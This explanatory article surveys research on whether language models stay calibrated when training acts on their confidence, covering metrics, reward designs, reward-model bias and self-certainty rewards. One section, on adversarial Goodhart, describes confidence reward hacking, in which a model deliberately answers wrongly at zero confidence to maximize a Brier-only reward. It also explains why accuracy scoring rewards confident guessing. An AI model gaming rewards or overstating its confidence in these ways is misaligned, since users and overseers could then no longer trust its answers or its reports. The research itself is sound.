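# Does calibration survive when AI models are trained on their own confidence?

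## Confidence, calibration and how training can act on them

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. For an AI model that answers questions, confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to its answer being correct. If the model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Most of the recent research concerns large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time and that people now consult on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics.

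Calibration matters because it helps users tell which answers are likely to be wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time, only one of which has confidence that tracks correctness. Users can pick out that model's doubtful answers, but they can't distinguish the other model's mistakes from its correct answers. The paper also reviews the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration figures in any of them. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from research groups that train smaller, open models.

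Developers can train a model on its own confidence, for instance by giving a higher reward when the confidence it reports fits the outcome. Calibration may not survive this training. Beforehand, the model's confidence carries some information because of how the model arrived at its answer. Training may change the reported confidence without changing the process behind it.

### Where a confidence number comes from

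A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and at each step assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The product of the token probabilities is tiny for a long answer, so researchers often use their geometric mean instead. Either result is called a token probability, and anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can compute it without asking the model anything. It is the probability that the model writes those words, not that they are true. It also depends heavily on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets, held the answers fixed, and changed only the text before them. The average token probability was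 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt originally used to generate the answers. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that this working usually settles the answer before the model states it, which inflates the probability of the answer's tokens.

Stated confidence is simpler to get, since it only requires prompting the model for an answer and a probability. This works with any model that returns text, and it is the only kind of confidence most users see. But the model generates the number like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it reflects the model's internal state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 paper on small models, reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time,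 whether they are right or wrong.

The same paper reports that a probe does better on the same questions. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is correct. It must first be trained on answers marked right or wrong. Damani and colleagues also tried a much larger classifier, a second full language model that reads the question and the reply and outputs a probability. This requires training and running two models.

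One can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 sampled replies name the same city, the agreement is 0.7. Free-text answers need to be grouped by meaning first, since "Paris" and "the French capital" should count as one answer. Agreement measures output consistency, which is how concentrated the answers are on one option. It can be high even when that option is wrong, because a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time.

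### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Write c for the confidence in an answer and z for the outcome, with z = 1 if the answer is correct and z = 0 if it is not. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c that the model uses,

P(z = 1 | confidence = c) = c.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, whatever its average level.

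Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual estimate of how far a model is from calibration. It sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting bin m by the number of answers nₘ that it holds:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Zero is best. The result depends on where one draws the bins and, in small samples, on luck.

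The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

It is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half:

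AUROC = P(c of a correct answer > c of an incorrect answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five of them correct, and uses three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

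With one bin per level, the gaps are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, so ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.22. For the Brier score, the correct answers contribute three squared errors of 0.01 and two of 0.09, and the incorrect answers contribute one of 0.81, two of 0.49 and two of 0.16. These add up to 2.32, and dividing by the ten answers gives 0.232. For AUROC, there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the incorrect answer has the higher confidence in 2, and the other 7 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (16 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.78.

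Now keep the ten answers and change only the numbers attached to them.

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, as above | 0.22 | 0.232 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.75, 0.5 and 0 in place of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.175 | 0.78 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 brings ECE to its ideal value but removes all discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, and the Brier score gets slightly worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE because ECE can be ideal even without discrimination. In the last row, each confidence level is replaced by the accuracy observed at that level. This improves ECE and the Brier score but leaves AUROC unchanged,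 because the answers stay in the same order.

In real systems, the confidence measure that ranks answers better can also be the worse calibrated one. In one experiment by Damani and colleagues, token probability ranked a trained model's answers better than a separate classifier did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.66) but was far worse calibrated (ECE 0.36 against 0.07). Someone who only wants to discard the weakest tenth of answers might well prefer token probability, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who needs to know the risk of error.

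A confidence number can describe either the chance that a particular reply is correct or the model's success rate on that question over many attempts, a distinction Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. If a model solves a question in seven attempts out of ten, a confidence of 0.7 matches its success rate, so the squared error is zero. Measured against single replies, which are either right or wrong, the same confidence has an average squared error, or Brier score, of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that the two versions of the Brier score always differ by the variance of correctness across replies, which is 0.21 in this example. A high Brier score against single replies may therefore result partly from the model answering inconsistently, as well as from poor confidence estimates.

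### How training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning continues the procedure by which a model learned to write in the first place. Trainers collect questions with the replies they would like to see, and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numerical weights) so that each token of the reply becomes more probable given the text before it. In the notation of Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, slightly simplified, the quantity to minimise is

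loss = − Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens).

Trainers can write the confidence level they want into example replies, which the model learns to imitate. The results depend heavily on how they choose that level. Wang and colleagues have the model attempt each question 50 times, then set the confidence for a given reply to the average of the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own score (1 if correct, 0 if not).

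In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of copying supplied ones. A program or a second model gives each reply a score, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring replies more probable. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, multiplies the loss above by the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline roughly equal to the expected reward. Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, the standard choice is a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the model learns only from replies it produces, it gets no feedback on confidence values it never writes.

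GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the version that researchers most often use for training on confidence. It samples a group of replies to the same question and computes the advantage of reply i from the rewards R in the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The group average serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need the second network that older methods use to estimate one. The update raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of replies with a negative one, with a limit on the size of each step. If all replies in the group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage. The probabilities of the reasoning, the answer and the confidence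 number are therefore all pushed in the same direction.

### Three relations between confidence and reward

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward with two functions, where f(c) is the reward for a correct answer given with confidence c and g(c) is the reward for an incorrect one.

The reward may not depend on the model's confidence. A correctness-only reward is f(c) = 1 for a correct answer and g(c) = 0 for a wrong one at every confidence level c, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded correct answer.

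The reward may favor high confidence itself, in which case f and g both rise with c. Rewards of this type are attractive because they need no answer key. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy, which means concentrating its token probabilities on few options. Other methods sample several replies from the model and reward those that agree with the majority answer.

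Or it may score confidence against the outcome, so that f rises and g falls. Damani and colleagues add the Brier score, with its sign reversed, to the correctness reward:

R = z − (c − z)², that is, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c²

The table shows this difference in the advantages that GRPO would compute for a group of four replies to one question. The middle column uses the simplest reward for high confidence, R = c.

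| Reply | Correctness only | Confidence itself | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confidence 0.9 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.04 |
| Correct, confidence 0.6 | +1.00 | −0.30 | +0.83 |
| Incorrect, confidence 0.9 | −1.00 | +0.90 | −1.43 |
| Incorrect, confidence 0.3 | −1.00 | −1.51 | −0.44 |

When the reward is correctness alone, the update doesn't distinguish a confidence of 0.9 from one of 0.6. When the reward is confidence, training reinforces the confident error just as strongly as the confident correct answer, and makes the hesitant correct answer less likely. The combined reward penalizes the confident error most, but the incorrect reply with a fitting confidence of 0.3 still gets a negative advantage, because the advantage applies to the whole reply, including the wrong answer.

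### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can happen into four types. It assumes a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric that has so far correlated with it. When a model is trained on its own confidence, the goal is a correct answer, and the metric is confidence or a score computed from it.

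Random error in a metric is enough to cause regressional Goodhart, because choosing cases with a high metric also tends to choose cases where the metric overstates the goal. Suppose every answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, and the model assigns it a confidence of 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability. Average confidence is 0.6, the same as accuracy. If a developer samples two answers to each question and keeps the more confident one, average confidence in the kept answers rises to 0.7, but accuracy remains 0.6. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

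In the extremal variant, optimizing a metric moves the system into a region where the metric no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Agreement among a model's samples is usually a fair sign of correctness, so majority voting works as a reward at first. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models how long training of this kind over many problems can push agreement toward 100% while accuracy falls. In the worst case, the AI model gives the same answer to every problem, so its agreement no longer depends on the question.

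The causal variant arises when the metric and the goal are correlated but the metric doesn't cause the goal. An easy question, for example, tends to make a model both confident and correct. Fine-tuning a model on replies that all end in "95% confident" raises its stated confidence without adding the knowledge that high confidence used to reflect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with answer length. If informative answers happen to be long, rewarding length produces longer answers that are no more informative.

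In adversarial Goodhart, a second party responds to the metric for its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect, named after the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The counterpart in confidence training is what Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly, with low confidence, because this gets a higher reward than trying. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, an honest attempt with a 0.6 chance of success and a stated confidence of 0.6 scores −0.24 on average, whereas deliberate nonsense with a confidence of 0 scores 0, the maximum. Training that reinforces whichever replies score best is enough to produce this behavior, even without a scheming model.

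### Worse than before, or worse on new questions?

People who say that training "breaks" calibration may be comparing the model with itself before training, on the same questions, or comparing the trained model's calibration in-domain, on the kind of questions used in training, with its calibration out-of-domain, on other kinds. The two comparisons can give different answers, as they did for Damani and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets, which range from trivia to graduate-level science.

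| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| After correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| After reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Correctness-only training improved ECE on HotpotQA and worsened it on the other sets. ECE fell on HotpotQA because the model got more answers right, even though its confidence no longer carried any information. After training, its ECE was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other sets, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same error rates that wrote 1.0 next to every answer would have the same figures to two decimals, because its ECE would equal its error rate.

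The reward with the Brier score improved calibration on both HotpotQA, the kind of question used in training, and the unfamiliar sets, but the trained model's ECE is still seven times as high on the unfamiliar sets. AUROC is nearly the same on both (0.69 and 0.68), so the model ranked its unfamiliar answers about as well as the familiar ones and mainly got the level of confidence wrong.

Even before training, the model's ECE was lower on the six other sets than on HotpotQA. The most likely reason is that it answered more of those questions correctly while its average confidence stayed about the same. If a model is overconfident at every level, its accuracy and its ECE add up to its average confidence, and here the sum is about 0.93 in both cases. A gap in ECE between two question sets after training can therefore come partly from their difficulty, and we can only tell how much training added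 by comparing it with the gap before training.

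## Rewards for correct or preferred answers that leave confidence unscored

Many training rewards depend only on whether an answer is right or whether people prefer it. Training with these rewards can still change a model's confidence, because it alters the same parameters that produce that confidence.

Pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, does score a model's probabilities. It uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, −log q for a token to which the model gave probability q. This loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that on questions of some kind answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and that the training text contains the right answers. If the model gives A probability q and B probability 1 − q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.7.

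A correctness-only reward is instead highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. If A is right 70% of the time and B the other 30%, a model that answers A with probability q and B otherwise has an expected reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which rises until q reaches 1. Moving q from 0.7 to 1 raises accuracy from 58% to 70%, but the model then gives A a token probability of 1.0 on questions where A is right only 70% of the time. The same holds for a preference reward, with "preferred" in place of "right". Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, offer this concentration on the most preferred answers as a reason why preference training may harm calibration.

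### Token probabilities before and after post-training

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. It tested the model on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and used the token probability of each option from A to D as the measure of confidence. OpenAI described the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

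*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained model and a version with added supervised fine-tuning were both trained with a proper scoring rule, and both were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). Given a pair of replies, DPO makes the one people preferred more probable relative to the other. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that calibration was worst after DPO.

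For more recent models, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran MMLU on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. These are the averages over the six models:

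| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Most of the loss of calibration therefore comes from post-training, and only a little from the chat format. In each family the larger model lost less. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Six models are too few to tell whether the loss keeps shrinking in models as large as the leading commercial systems.

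### Reward models that favor confident replies

Stated confidence can go wrong in another way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model gives each reply a score R, and its training minimizes

loss = − log σ(R(chosen reply) − R(rejected reply)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to write replies with high scores. At no point does anyone compare a stated confidence with the truth. If the reward model has learned to favor assured replies, the language model will learn to sound assured.

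Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected reply, and added a line stating a confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. The table gives results for ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and for Tulu-2-DPO, a language model whose probabilities imply a reward.

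| Comparison | Counted result | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected reply, no confidence given | Prefers the chosen reply | 92% | 75% |
| Two copies of the chosen reply, high against low confidence | Prefers high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Two copies of the rejected reply, high against low confidence | Prefers high confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Chosen reply with low confidence against rejected reply with high | Prefers the chosen reply | 41% | 64% |

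Preferring high confidence is reasonable when the reply is good. The bias shows in the rejected replies, where ArmoRM scored the confident copy higher 2,598 times and the unconfident copy higher 374 times. Adding a single number also made ArmoRM score the worse reply higher in most pairs. Some replies may have been rejected for their tone or length, so high confidence in them isn't always an error, but that can hardly explain a seven-to-one ratio.

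Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. PPO-M retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, so that it learns to rank high confidence above low for the chosen reply and low above high for the rejected one. In their Llama-based reward model, this raised the share of rejected replies for which the low-confidence copy won from 6% to 62%. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, obtains the score r for the rest of the reply, and computes

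reward = r + 2 (r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and a reply one point below average loses 0.8.

They then trained Llama3-8B in several ways and tested it on six question sets. The averages below are for answers given without written reasoning.

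| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO, no prompts ask for confidence | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The paper's figures show that ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration, although its summary states that PPO degrades it. Across two models, six question sets and two ways of prompting, ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13. The damage is clearest in the third row, where some training prompts asked for a confidence and the biased reward model scored the whole reply. Accuracy and ECE in that row add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 on every question set, so the model must have stated the maximum confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell close to 0.5.

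Both repairs lower confidence but hardly improve discrimination over the original model. One reason may be that the PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best value to state is 1 when the expected score is above average and 0 when it is below. Neither repair uses an answer key, so whether a reply counts as good depends only on the reward model's score. A version of PPO-M for DPO worked better on Mistral-7B, lowering average ECE from 0.40 to 0.26 and raising AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61.

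Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. All five preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge in front ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think"). When the correct answer carried the hedge and the wrong one didn't, the models' accuracy at picking the correct one dropped by 22.6% on average.

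Fein and colleagues also let each reward model choose between the labels low, medium and high confidence for a correct answer. They then measured how well the choice tracked whether the reward model itself had ranked that answer first. The correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. As a repair, they averaged the reward model's internal activations over examples with and without a given feature, took the difference as a direction p, and removed part of the activation h along it:

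new h = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model and fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The direction evidently contains both the bias and useful information about certainty, so developers would have to tune the strength for each reward model. The study doesn't test how much of the bias a language model picks up in training.

### Is stated confidence better than the model's probabilities?

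Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that users could partly get around the damage to calibration by asking the model for its confidence. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with about half the ECE. Because most of these models did not expose token probabilities, the researchers used output consistency instead, measured as the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one.

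| ECE | Agreement of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Claude 1, trivia | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Claude 1, science | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Much of the gain came from how the question was asked. In the last column, the model had to list four possible answers with a probability for each, and Tian and colleagues used the most probable one. They compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. With a single guess, GPT-4 improved only slightly on the science questions, and Claude 1 got worse.

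Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. When they asked their six post-trained models for a percentage, average ECE was 0.61, against 0.22 for token probabilities. At least part of this gap arises because they asked about all four options of each question separately, including the three wrong ones. A higher token probability for one option leaves less for the others, but a model can state 90% for all four. If it does, its average confidence is 0.90, only a quarter of the options are correct, and its ECE is 0.65. The result reflects how readily models endorse an answer put in front of them more than how confident they are in answers they would choose themselves.

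In the same experiment, models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, or in the user's turn, and then asked the model how likely they were to be correct. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average for answers in the assistant's turn, and ratings in words, converted to numbers, were 27 points higher. ECE was also higher, by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for ratings in words. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, so the increase doesn't come from knowledge about the answer. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating removes some of the overconfidence without retraining.

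### Why guessing pays under a correctness-only reward

When a program can check answers, developers can avoid a reward model and its biases. But a reward for correctness alone still doesn't reward the model for expressing doubt. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

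This reward also does not stop the stated confidence from drifting, perhaps in a particular direction. The update reinforces everything in a successful reply, including the stated confidence, so if high numbers occur more often in correct replies, they will become more common in all replies. This would fit the result of Damani and colleagues, whose model's confidence was no longer informative after training on correctness alone.

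Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that guessing is optimal under accuracy scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer key. They focus mainly on benchmarks because developers use benchmark scores to choose data and training methods. Of ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may rate it below an answer with factual errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

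Their remedy is to choose a threshold t, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. An answer with a 0.9 chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, one with a chance of 0.75 earns 0, and one with a chance of 0.6 loses 0.6. (The 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. That is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

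The same rule can also give 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. This shifts and rescales the penalty version's scores, which doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

School exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when errors go unpunished and be more cautious when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, the score depends partly on how well the model's caution happens to match the examiner's. But even when the penalty is stated, the model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether it puts its chance of being right above or below the threshold t. To distinguish a confidence of 0.8 from one of 0.95, the reward must depend on the confidence the model states.

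### How current models do

Kalai and colleagues tried their rule on four leading models in February 2026, using SimpleQA. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
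| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct, even though it had been instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were correct. All four were thus overconfident on these questions, many of which are obscure. The results may not apply to the successors that developers have since released.

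Developers publish few figures for stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent model families. They note that the GPT-4 report did include such results, but later releases did not follow its example. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, publishes models' calibration error. Kalai and colleagues note that in mid-2025 it was above 70% for most models, none of which had reached 30% accuracy. Those figures are out of date because leading models now answer far more of these questions correctly, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

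Outside researchers have measured older or smaller commercial models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an ECE of 0.21 for GPT-4o and reduced it to 0.07 by using a small pretrained model's confidence as a guide. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) asked GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano for their confidence when rating texts. Their ECEs were 0.33 and 0.27, respectively, for rating humor in edited headlines, and 0.62 and 0.45 for rating how much control a text expresses.

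A correction curve fitted to labeled examples reduced all four values to about 0.03 or less. On the headlines, however, both models still had a Brier score of 0.23 after correction, barely better than the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to every answer.

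## Rewards and selection that favour high confidence

Many subjects have no answer key and no program that can check answers. In 2025 several research groups tried to train models without either by using each model's own certainty as the reward.

### Rewards computed from the model's certainty

Suppose a reply has T tokens, the vocabulary has V tokens, and pₜ(v) is the probability the model gives to token v at step t. RENT, the method of *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards low average entropy:

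R = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, propose Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. This measures how far the token probabilities are from being all equal:

R = −(1/(T × V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v))

With a vocabulary of two tokens, moving the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the entropy reward from −0.69 to −0.33 and self-certainty from 0 to 0.51. At 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy reward is −0.06 and self-certainty is 1.61. The entropy reward can't exceed 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit.

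*Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) uses the simplest reward, the probability of the whole reply. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards agreement among replies. Its method samples 64 replies to a question, treats the most common answer as correct, and gives 1 to each reply that matches it and 0 to the others.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems from a harder competition) before and after training.

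| Reward | Model | Training questions | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 separate problems | 54.4% → 61.2% | – |
| Low entropy (RENT) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The test questions | 76.2% → 82.3% | 11.0% → 27.0% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The test questions | 46.7% → 83.4% | 12.9% → 40.2% |

These are large gains for methods that use no answers. Zhao and colleagues' model came close to the 63.6% it reached when trained with a correctness-only reward, and it did better on programming problems (15.3% against 8.5%). But the RENT and TTRL models trained on the test questions, so their results measure how well a model adapts to a known set of questions. The TTRL model's score also fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

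### Why the likelier answer takes over

Suppose a model chooses between two answers on every question and gives one of them a probability p of 0.6. If this probability is calibrated at the start, the likelier answer is right on 60 of every 100 questions. With enough samples, the likelier answer wins every majority vote.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under the majority reward when a penalty of weight β discourages large changes to the model. This policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). A real update moves the model only part of the way to this policy, so we assume here that each round of training doubles the odds. Confidence is the token probability of the answer the model gives.

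| Rounds | p | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Accuracy improves by eight points, but a perfectly calibrated model becomes badly overconfident. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on the 60 questions where the likelier answer is right, and falls from 40% to zero on the other 40. Confidence rises to 1 on all of them. Answers that started at 0.95 also end at 1, so confidence no longer separates strong beliefs from weak ones. A correctness-only reward also concentrates probability on one answer, but it is the answer marked correct in the answer key, so the model can learn an answer to which it had given low probability.

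He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if that answer keeps its majority and each update makes it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar proof. To test this in practice, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy-based reward. Training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong, on 22 problems, and its top answer changed between right and wrong on the other three.

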